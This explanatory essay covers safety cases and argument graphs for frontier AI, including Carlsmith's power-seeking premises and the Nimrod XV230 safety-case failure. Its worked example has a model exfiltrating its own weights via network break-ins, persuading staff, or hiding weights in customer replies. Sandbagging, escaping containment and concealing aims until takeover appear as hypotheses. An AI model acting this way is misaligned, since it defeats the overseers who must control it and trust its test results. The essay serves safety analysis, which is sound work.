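# Argument graphs and safety cases for advanced AI

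## What a safety case is and how an argument graph sets it out

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the case. A reviewer then examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator relies on it when deciding whether the system may go into service. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, AI companies, researchers and governments have been working out how to write them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

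An argument graph is a diagram of a safety case's argument. Its nodes are claims and pieces of evidence, and its links show which nodes support which. Some safety cases for AI models are written in plain prose, without a graph. But a long case may contain dozens of claims, and a graph makes it easier for readers to find a claim they doubt and see which other claims depend on it.

### The four parts of a safety case

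Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In the paper's sketch of a case, the developer has to show that a model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. An objective can also be a comparison, such as the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI cases to use looser objectives, such as that a model stays below a set level of dangerous capability. Ultimately, though, a safety case has to be about outcomes rather than process, because a developer could run the best available tests on a model that is not safe.

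In the arguments, the developer explains why the evidence is enough to conclude that the system meets its objectives, usually by breaking each objective into smaller claims. The evidence consists of observable facts: results of tests on the model, mathematical forecasts, proofs, expert judgements and the company's plans for handling incidents. The scope covers the conditions under which the case holds, including which safeguards are running, who can use the model and how long the case remains valid. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

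The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe. This makes a safety case more demanding than a safety framework, which is a company-wide policy that lists the dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. A developer can follow its framework fully and still have no safety case, because the case must also show why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe to release.

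### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. Every plant needs a licence under the Act, and *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that a standard condition of the licence is that the operator produces and maintains an adequate safety case. In the chemical industry, an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to write a safety report on their own sites. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was that regulations should require a safety case for every installation.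 Aviation and defence also adopted the method, and Britain's Ministry of Defence now requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires. These regimes rest on much the same idea, that whoever creates a risk knows it best and should have to show that they control it, while a competent regulator challenges what they say.

That thinking appealed to people worried about AI, because nobody could yet write rules that would reliably make a model safe, and most of the expertise sat inside a few companies. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed a way to build such cases for advanced AI, and Buhl and colleagues followed later that year. The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, started a programme of safety-case sketches and took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence. Two companies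 already had something similar in their policies. Anthropic had written of "affirmative cases" for its more capable future models, and Google DeepMind had written of a safety case to be tested by a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because test flights ended without a crash, yet most AI cases argue from tests on a finished model. If the methods don't carry over to AI, the good reputation that safety cases earned in other fields doesn't either. That seems right as an objection to the appeal to precedent, but it is a weaker objection to the definition itself, and Buhl and colleagues do advise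 developers to start drafting the case during design and keep revising it after release.

### Drawing the argument

Early safety cases did not have to contain an explicit argument. That requirement came in the 1970s, and the practice of organising the argument around claims came in the 1990s, according to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which sets out a stricter method of the same name. Two notations for drawing the argument emerged in the same decade: Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York.

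Take an invented model, M, which a company offers through a chat service. The company wants to show that M cannot get a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's data centre. In CAE, with indentation in place of lines and boxes, the argument might look like this:

```
Claim C1: In the chat service, until the end of 2027, M cannot
          get its weights out of the data centre.
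    Argument A1: M would need to get past the network or the staff.
    Side-warrant W1: M has no third route.
        Evidence E1: the security team's survey of routes
    Claim C2: M cannot break through the network defences.
        Argument A2: a model that fails practice break-ins
                     will fail at the real one.
        Evidence E2: log of M failing 40 of 40 practice break-ins
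    Claim C3: M cannot talk a member of staff into sending the weights.
        Argument A3: staff treat a dummy file like the real one.
        Evidence E3: report of a trial in which 200 staff
                     refused to send M a dummy file
```

C1 is the top-level claim, the conclusion the whole case is meant to establish, and C2 and C3 are sub-claims. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, and an evidence node is usually a summary with a link to a longer report. An argument node describes how the sub-claims or evidence below a claim are supposed to support it. The word "argument" is ambiguous, because Buhl and colleagues, like users of GSN, use it for the whole hierarchy of claims. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid the ambiguity by calling a single link an argument step.

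W1 is a side-warrant: a stated reason why the claims below a step are enough to establish the claim above it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the link between evidence and a claim its warrant. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) has a homely illustration. A knock at the door supports the claim that your friend is very likely outside, but only given that you expect your friend at about that time. Bloomfield and Rushby call the same thing a side claim or side condition. In the example, C2 and C3 might both be true while M escapes by some other way, so on their own they merely suggest C1. Adding W1 makes the step deductive, meaning that the truth of everything below guarantees the truth of what stands above:

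$$C_2 \land C_3 \land W_1 \Rightarrow C_1$$

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to meet this standard eventually. If a step does not yet meet it, they suggest adding a dummy side claim that something is missing, with no evidence under it, as a standing reminder to the authors.

The same argument in GSN has different parts:

```
Goal G1: M cannot get its weights out of the data centre.
    Context X1: the chat service, until the end of 2027
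    Strategy S1: argue over each route out of the data centre
        Assumption U1: M has no route except the network and the staff.
        Justification J1: the security team plans its work by route.
        Goal G2: M cannot break through the network defences.
            Solution N1: log of M failing 40 of 40 practice break-ins
        Goal G3: M cannot talk a member of staff into sending the weights.
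            Solution N2: report of the trial with 200 staff
```

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains, represents claims as goals, argument steps as strategies, and references to evidence as solutions. Each type of element has its own shape, and there are two kinds of arrow, one for support and one for context. The arrows may never form a loop, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. A context or an assumption applies to everything beneath the point where the author attaches it. A justification explains why the author chose a goal or strategy and applies only to that element. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a claim that the author has not yet supported.

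The two drawings differ most in how they treat the third route. In the CAE version, W1 is a claim like any other, so a reader would notice if nothing supported it. The GSN version makes it an assumption, which SCSC defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". This shows the reader what the company takes for granted but leaves out the security team's survey. A GSN author who has the survey can make the statement a goal with its own solution, or can put a small black square on the link, which stands for a separate argument about how far to trust that step. GSN is better at showing context. The CAE version puts the limits on time and place in the wording of C1, where a hurried reader may miss them.

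The GSN version also omits A2 and A3, because in GSN a goal connects straight to its evidence. Adelard allows the same shortcut in CAE if the reasoning is straightforward or the audience knows it well. Feakins and colleagues criticise a CAE argument about AI and cyberattacks for resting a claim of no risk directly on evidence. Adelard's rules do not forbid this, but the step from "the model failed our tests" to "the model cannot do this" is rarely straightforward, and it is the part of the argument that reviewers will most want to examine.

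### Steps that need every sub-claim and steps that need one

C1 needs both C2 and C3. If M can get past the network, it makes no difference how stubborn the staff are. Other steps need only one of their sub-claims. Suppose the company wanted to show something weaker, that M cannot run a copy of itself on outside computers. M would have to get its weights out and would then have to rent and set up machines able to run them. Failure at either stage stops it, so the company can rely on C1 or on a new claim, C4, that M cannot set up the machines:

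$$C_1 \lor C_4 \Rightarrow C_0$$

Confidence combines differently in the two cases. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of C2, 95% sure of C3 and 98% sure of W1. If the three are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply these figures, which makes the reviewer about 88% sure of C1, less sure than of C2, C3 or W1 alone. A case with many layers of such steps therefore needs very strong evidence at the bottom. Now suppose the reviewer is also 90% sure of C4. C0 fails only if C1 and C4 are both false, and if their failures are independent, the chance of that is about 12% times 10%, or a little over 1%. But if M were hiding its abilities in all the company's tests, both claims could fail together, and the doubt about C0 could be as high as 10%.

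Neither notation does much to distinguish arguments that are all required from alternatives where any one is enough. In GSN, all the goals under a goal are required together. Even when an author draws two separate strategies beneath one goal, both are necessary under the SCSC standard. GSN has a symbol for choice, a solid diamond that an author can label "1 of 3", but it belongs to reusable patterns, and the author has to remove it or settle the choice before the case is final. (SCSC makes an exception for templates that come with the data for filling them in.) Bloomfield and Rushby likewise treat a reasoning step as ideally a conjunction. Because a backup argument would otherwise look the same as a second requirement, an author who means "either of these will do" has to say so in words, for instance with a strategy that reads "argue that M fails in at least one of two stages".

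### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt which, if it holds, undermines a claim, a step or a piece of evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual three names. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in a step, such that everything below it could be true and the claim above it false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The example could attract one of each:

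```
Against claim C3 (rebutting)
    D1: In an unannounced drill, M talked a night-shift engineer
        into sending the weights.
Against argument step A1 (undercutting)
    D2: M could send its weights out piece by piece, hidden in
        its replies to customers.
Against evidence E2 (undermining)
    D3: A fault in the test software recorded successful
        break-ins as failures.
```

The terms are not quite settled. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, separates doubts about a claim from doubts about evidence in the same way, but Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for evidence that is too thin or does not bear on its claim. Attaching the doubt in the right place matters more than the choice of term. SCSC warns that people tend to attack a piece of evidence when the fault lies in how the author uses it. Its standard lets a critic draw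 a dashed arrow against any element or link and put a cross through whatever is defeated.

Sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by a model on a test, is a good example. Suppose M failed the practice break-ins on purpose. The log, E2, is then perfectly accurate: M did fail 40 times out of 40. The fault lies in A2, the step from failing to being unable. Bloomfield and Rushby have a way of bringing this out, which is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. They cite a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim. If $p$ is the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and $q$ the chance of seeing it when the claim is false, the measure is:

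$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

In an invented example, 40 failures are 99% likely if M cannot break in and 5% likely if M can break in and does its best. The measure is then about 0.90, which is strong support. But if a capable M would hide its ability nine times out of ten, the second figure rises to 90% and the measure drops to about 0.05, so the same log gives almost no support. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers, and comparing the two likelihoods is useful for any test result, even without exact figures.

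In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team gathers evidence about each defeater. The team drops the defeater if the evidence refutes it, and must change the argument or the AI system if the evidence sustains it. If D2 held up, the company might limit how much text M can send to any one customer, and then add a third sub-claim that the limit works. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow for residual doubt, a defeater that nobody has removed but whose risk someone has examined and knowingly accepted. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each defeater was included, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do. The record is especially valuable for doubts that the team has dismissed, since a reviewer can then check whether the dismissal was fair.

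D1, D2 or D3 alone would break the argument for C1. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the critic to an attacker in computer security, who needs only one hole, while the defender has to close them all.

### Four families of argument

The graphs for AI systems differ mainly in their claims about the model. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four categories, which most later work on the subject has adopted.

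- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it.
- Control: the model might be able to cause one if left alone, but the measures around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one and will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the model is safe.

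The example about M is a control argument, because it depends on the data centre's defences and on alert staff. It would be an inability argument if the company could show that M could not copy its weights even from an unguarded server. Both kinds of argument rely on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. Here, the proxy tasks are the practice break-ins. Clymer and colleagues require that the model still fail after the developer has trained it specifically to succeed, a condition the example does not meet. Without that effort, known as elicitation, the model may fail only because nobody asked it in the right way. The developer must also show that its red team is about as good as real users at finding ways to cause harm, which they admit could be difficult.

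They expected developers to move through the families in order as models grew more powerful. Buhl and colleagues agreed that developers would start with inability arguments, which would stop working once a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Developers would then need another kind of argument, and in 2024 there were no well-established methods for making one. None of the specific arguments that Clymer and colleagues collected got full marks on all three of their criteria, which were how soon a developer could use the argument, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems.

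### Valid graphs and sound ones

A graph can follow every rule of its notation and still fail to prove its top-level claim. SCSC says in the standard that GSN documents an argument and that using it does not make the argument true. It matters more whether the graph is valid and sound. A graph is valid if its top-level claim must be true whenever everything it rests on is true. It is sound if it is valid and everything it rests on is true. For example, a graph that supported C1 only with the claim that no AI model can send data over a network would follow the notation and be valid, but it would be unsound because that claim is false.

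Buhl and colleagues say reviewers must check that the sub-claims imply the objective, and then that the evidence adequately supports the sub-claims. The first check is largely a matter of logic, and a careful reader can do much of it by reading the safety case. The second requires knowledge of the system and often new tests, and its result is never certain. Bloomfield and Rushby model their standard on a mathematical proof, but the premises of a safety case are only "reasonable or plausible", so its conclusion is too.

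Side-warrants turn problems with the validity of a step into problems with the truth of a claim. Without W1, the step from C2 and C3 to C1 is invalid, but the gap is easy to miss because nothing marks it. With W1, the step is valid, and the possibility that M could secretly send out its weights in replies to customers is a reason to think W1 is false. A reviewer who suspects a third route can then dispute W1 and ask for a survey, E1.

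## Graphing the argument that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe

An argument graph can also have as its top-level claim that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. People who believe this have mostly made their case in books and essays. Readers often reject the conclusion without knowing which step they disagree with, and a graph helps them find that step.

A defeater that breaks a step in an argument for danger removes one reason for alarm, but the system may still do harm in some other way. In a safety case, the developer can no longer claim that the system is safe once a defeater breaks a necessary step.

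### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe into six premises and puts a probability on each. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, and his premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from having power over people.

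Carlsmith wrote in prose. Drawn in CAE, the argument looks like this:

```
Claim R0: By 2070, AI systems that seek power in unintended ways
          will have caused an existential catastrophe.
    P1 (65%): It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
    P2 (80%): There are strong incentives to build them.
    P3 (40%): Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are
              much harder to build than systems that would, but that
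              still look attractive to deploy.
    P4 (65%): Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and
              do more than $1 trillion of damage.
    P5 (40%): This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently
              lost power.
    P6 (95%): That loss is an existential catastrophe.
```

Each percentage is conditional on the premises above it. The 40% for P3, for instance, is Carlsmith's estimate for a world in which P1 and P2 have already come true. He can therefore multiply the figures without assuming that the premises are independent:

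$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

P5 and P6 would logically be enough to establish R0. The other four premises are useful because hardly anyone can sensibly estimate the probability of P5 without first thinking about how it would come true.

Carlsmith based P1 on his own forecast of AI progress. He doubted P2 a little because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work that seems to need a planner. On P3, he expected perfect safety to be very hard to achieve, but he was much less sure that safety would be hard to achieve in the conditions a system would actually meet, since ordinary testing should expose many faults. P4 and P5 depend largely on how people respond to early accidents. He thought people might still respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

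He was uncertain about the result, which ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he put low or high estimates into every premise. He also called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the separate premises, so readers of the report cannot tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

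Even the original 5% is very high by the standards of a safety case. Spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, it comes to about one in a thousand per year. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch was one in ten million, for a far smaller disaster.

### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks that multiplying a string of probabilities in this way is misleading, and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example, described in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction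 markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in full. Yudkowsky argues that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened, so their estimates for later stages stay too low. They also forget that an outcome can come about in more than one way. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can drive an estimate towards zero by adding stages.

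Nate Soares applied this objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably unsure about each of $n$ steps will end up with a probability near 1 in $2^n$, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares then made his own estimates. He got 77% with a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix and about 69% with all six premises, and he thought both were too low.

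Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. His three-premise version also came to about 5%, but this is a weak check because he already knew the six-premise answer and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He had also reframed the argument as reasons why humanity would be fine, which gave about 95%. Soares objected that humanity survives in this version if any one premise fails, so the list of steps still favours survival. He suggested also writing an argument in which survival requires several things to go right, such as 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had a 22.5% chance of surviving.

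In his replies, which Soares published alongside the review, Carlsmith answered that some conclusions do require many things to happen. He saw no fallacy in multiplying probabilities when the prediction is that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thought the skill was in splitting an argument where it naturally divides. AI arriving, alignment being hard and people failing to cope seemed to him to be separate matters that a reasonable person could doubt largely independently. He also thought that nearly every story of this kind of catastrophe involves most of his premises. He replied that the survival argument's three conditions are not strictly necessary, because humanity would have some chance even with less than 20 years to prepare.

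Kaufman defends the method more generally. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total.

A later exercise suggests that the effect is real. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports how superforecasters, people the company Good Judgment had picked for their record of accurate predictions, rated his premises. In May 2023 their median estimate of the probability that all six premises would come true was 1%. Multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives only about 0.2%. The product of those medians need not equal the median for all six together, even if each forecaster's estimates are consistent, so the splitting may not explain the whole gap. Soares's two totals differ in the same direction.

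A low product is therefore poor evidence that the risk is low, though these problems don't show that the risk is high. In an argument for danger, multiplying too many cautious figures makes the danger look smaller. The same mistake matters less in a safety case, where it makes the system look less safe than it is and the developer has to find better evidence. An easy precaution is to ask people for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step, and then ask them to explain any gap between the overall figure and the product.

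### Who disputes which premise

The premises are more useful for finding disagreements than for calculating an overall probability. Soares's figures were offhand estimates, given to the nearest five percentage points.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| P2: strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
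| P3: safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| P4: over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| P5: humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| P6: this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They expected powerful AI and thought it would be hard to make safe, but they did not expect this to end with humanity losing control. P5 alone accounts for an eightfold difference between their product and Carlsmith's.

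Soares is at the other extreme on P5. He thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world may never get a warning. If it did, he expects people would waste it. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, after which he predicted that governments would not even stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after much smaller accidents. He thought that an AI that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he doubted that it would happen. The exchange changed Carlsmith's thinking a little. He said he had been considering a change to P5, because a world that has already suffered the damage in P4 may be much closer to losing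 control than he had allowed.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about P3. Soares compared hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that your code has no bugs, and he thought developers would have to solve it in the short time before somebody else deployed a dangerous system. Carlsmith expected developers to have years to work with systems advanced enough to learn from. He also gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems simply do what people train them to do.

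P2 assumes that useful systems will be planners with goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) begins her outline of the case she criticises with a similar premise, that a superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed". She lists the usual reasons: such systems would be valuable, training may produce them by accident, and some theoretical arguments suggest that a slightly goal-directed system would become more so.

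P3 and P4 rest on the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all have a reason to seek it. Some researchers have tried to prove this in theorems. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to these theorems, using those by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) and by Turner and colleagues (2021) as its main examples. In an argument graph, these challenges are doubts about the support for a claim, because AI systems might seek power even if none of the theorems showed it.

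P6 is partly a question of ethics. People who expect the AI systems in charge to create a good future could accept everything else and still reject R0. Carlsmith thought this unlikely but admitted he had not considered it much. The superforecasters' 40% did not sway him, because skill at forecasting events is little help with a philosophical question. Their other answers moved him only somewhat, because he did not find the written arguments persuasive and had already allowed for thoughtful people giving lower numbers.

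### Mapping the wider debate

A chain of six premises cannot show the many ways these questions affect one another. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to expand it into a much larger map. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the resulting map, which the team based on a literature review and conversations with experts. Manheim, Englander and colleagues presented the map in a series of posts, with separate posts on paths to human-level AI, how suddenly AI might improve, how training can produce unintended goals, and how AI could cause a catastrophe.

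The map's nodes are disputed hypotheses. An arrow from one to another means that learning about the first should change your estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, if advanced AI systems turn out to be agents with goals of their own, they are more likely to try to improve themselves or design successors. Whether they could do so is a separate question. Their inclination and ability together affect how fast AI would improve, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. Small nodes marked AND, OR or NOT show how hypotheses combine. The map also includes different kinds of catastrophe. A single system or a coalition might seize a decisive advantage over everyone else, or people might gradually lose control without such a takeover.

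This partly answers the multiple-stage objection, because the map can show alternative routes and include arrows from one hypothesis to each of the others it affects. It also helps with a common frustration in these debates, because two people who argue about the chance of disaster may discover that they really disagree about a much earlier step, such as what human evolution can teach us about AI.

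The graph could not show who was right. The team built the first version in software that accepts probabilities, and planned to collect estimates from experts and run many random simulations. But an arrow alone does not show how strongly one hypothesis bears on another, and any total would depend on whose estimates were used. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding routes to a disaster can bias an estimate upward, just as adding steps can bias it downward. If somebody lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster and gives each only a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%, which may mostly reflect the length of the list.

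### A trial on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Carlsmith's chain and the MTAIR map show what people believe and how their beliefs connect. A safety case also needs evidence for each claim. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reviews evidence for a set of claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. Researchers can test one of these claims, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

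Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, went further and applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 to an argument for danger. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone. The trial was a stress test for a broader method of checking whether decision-makers understand the cases they rely on. Their sketch of the book's argument has four sub-claims, all of them required:

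```
Claim: If anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques,
       it causes a civilisational catastrophe.
    A. Reachable: current techniques can produce superintelligence.
        A1: Capability grows with computing power and data.
        A2: No barrier stops this growth too early.
    B. Unaligned: the system's goals do not protect human survival.
        B1: Developers can neither specify nor inspect its goals.
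        B2: Whatever its goals are, it has reason to seek power.
        B3: It need not hate people; indifference is enough.
    C. Overpowers: people cannot restrain the system.
        C1: It gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
        C2: It escapes containment.
    D. Irreversible: people cannot learn from the failure.
        D1: Nobody gets a second try after extinction.
        D2: The system hides its aims until it is too late.
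```

Barrett and colleagues note that the top-level claim could also serve as a defeater against a claim that advanced AI will be safe enough. The argument for the top-level claim would then be a counter-case, a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

A1 has the most direct evidence, since successive models have achieved higher test scores. B1 has some experimental support. In games such as CoinRun, trained agents pursued the wrong goal when conditions differed from those in training. But the agents were narrow, and researchers dispute how far the result applies to language models. Support for B2 comes mostly from theory, including a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For C, the paper lists research showing that AI systems act faster than human institutions can respond, along with informal analyses of how a system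 might gain power through hacking, money or hired people. Neither comes close to showing that a system could overpower humanity. D1 is true almost by definition. D2 rests on evidence that current models can recognise their situation and on the reasoning that a clever system would not reveal aims that people would punish.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the claim about past progress and gets weaker as the argument moves towards systems that nobody has built. The top-level claim needs all four sub-claims, so a long record of rising test scores does little to make up for weak evidence under C.

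Barrett and colleagues also looked for what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough to aid understanding, such as a frictionless surface in physics. They judged "capability scales with compute/data" true enough of the past, but noted as a possible defeater that it may not hold all the way to superintelligence. They also accepted three other simplifications: nobody can list all the goals a system has learned, people should model systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) as seeking power, and a powerful misaligned system will hide its aims until it is confident of winning.

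The verdict on power-seeking looks generous. The team's stated reason is that training rewards success and power helps a system succeed, which is close to restating the theory. The paper does not cite or answer Thorstad's challenges. Nobody can yet measure how far a future superintelligence will depart from the paper's model, the way a physicist can measure how far a real surface departs from the frictionless one.

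Barrett and colleagues make much the same point more generally by sorting systems by how well people can check claims about them. Engineers can test some existing systems thoroughly and others only in part. For a planned system that resembles earlier ones, they can argue from its predecessors and from mature theory. Superintelligence has no predecessors, so the argument rests entirely on analogies and theories, and reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning. The team suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious defeaters to the book's argument. It also cited a 2025 study by Vermeer and colleagues on how hard it is to make a well-founded claim that AI will inevitably cause human extinction.

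Barrett and colleagues found gaps that a reader of the book might miss. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence. Their case for it depends on the catastrophe claim and two others, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. The book argues for these two far less fully. The top-level claim also covers only current techniques, so it does not rule out a safer way of training AI, and it does not cover harm from people misusing weaker systems.

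A team of four ran this small trial with a research leader and Bloomfield's help, and had 12 weeks for it and a longer exercise. They sketched the book's argument but did not formally weigh the evidence. They concluded that the method could handle even this much uncertainty, but Bloomfield, a co-author, had invented the method. The exercise does at least show that the notation can represent such an argument and show which claims depend on theory, but it gives no reason to think that the top-level claim is true or false.

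For systems this hard to check, the team advises governments and companies to take steps they can learn from, such as gradual deployment, and to keep the ability to recover from a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that D rules this out, because a superintelligent system would behave well at every early step and no one could recover from the first serious mistake. The same objection applies to Carlsmith's hope of learning from years of work with advanced systems. Whether gradual deployment is sensible or fatal depends largely on D2, and the evidence for D2 comes from systems much weaker than the ones it describes.

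## How the Nimrod aircraft's safety case missed a fatal fault

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner, and XV230 had entered service in 1969. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before the explosion. The Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to look into the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is probably the best-known account of a safety case that failed.

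### The duct and the fuel

Eleven minutes after XV230 finished refuelling from a tanker aircraft, the crew had warnings of fire and smoke, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They made their last radio contact five minutes later. The fire was in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment low in the fuselage that had no automatic extinguisher and that nobody could reach in flight.

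A duct carrying very hot air ran through the bay. Haddon-Cave's review traced the danger to three design decisions: the original duct in about 1969, a cooling system added to it in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling as the next most likely source. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, explains in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* that overflowing fuel could have come out of a valve further forward, run back along the fuselage and got into the bay. If that is what happened, every part of the aircraft was working as designed, and an inspection of XV230 that morning would have found nothing broken. To find the danger, somebody had to think about how the duct, the valve and the refuelling equipment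 might affect one another. Regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft since September 2002 so that people would consider such interactions.

BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In CAE, the reasoning about a fire in the bay would look roughly like this, with defeaters taken from the errors that the manual lists:

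```
Claim N1: A serious fire in the dry bay is very unlikely.
    Claim N2: Fuel hardly ever gets into the bay.
        Evidence: a coupling leaks once in a million flying hours
            D1: The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988,
                and one a fortnight by 2006.
        D2: Fuel can also overflow during refuelling.
    Claim N3: The duct is unlikely to ignite any fuel.
        Evidence: the duct is in use only when the engines start
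            D3: Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
        Evidence: insulation keeps the surface cooler
            D4: The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition.
    Claim N4: The aircraft can detect and put out a fire there.
        Evidence: the bay's fire detection and suppression system
            D5: The bay had no such system.
```

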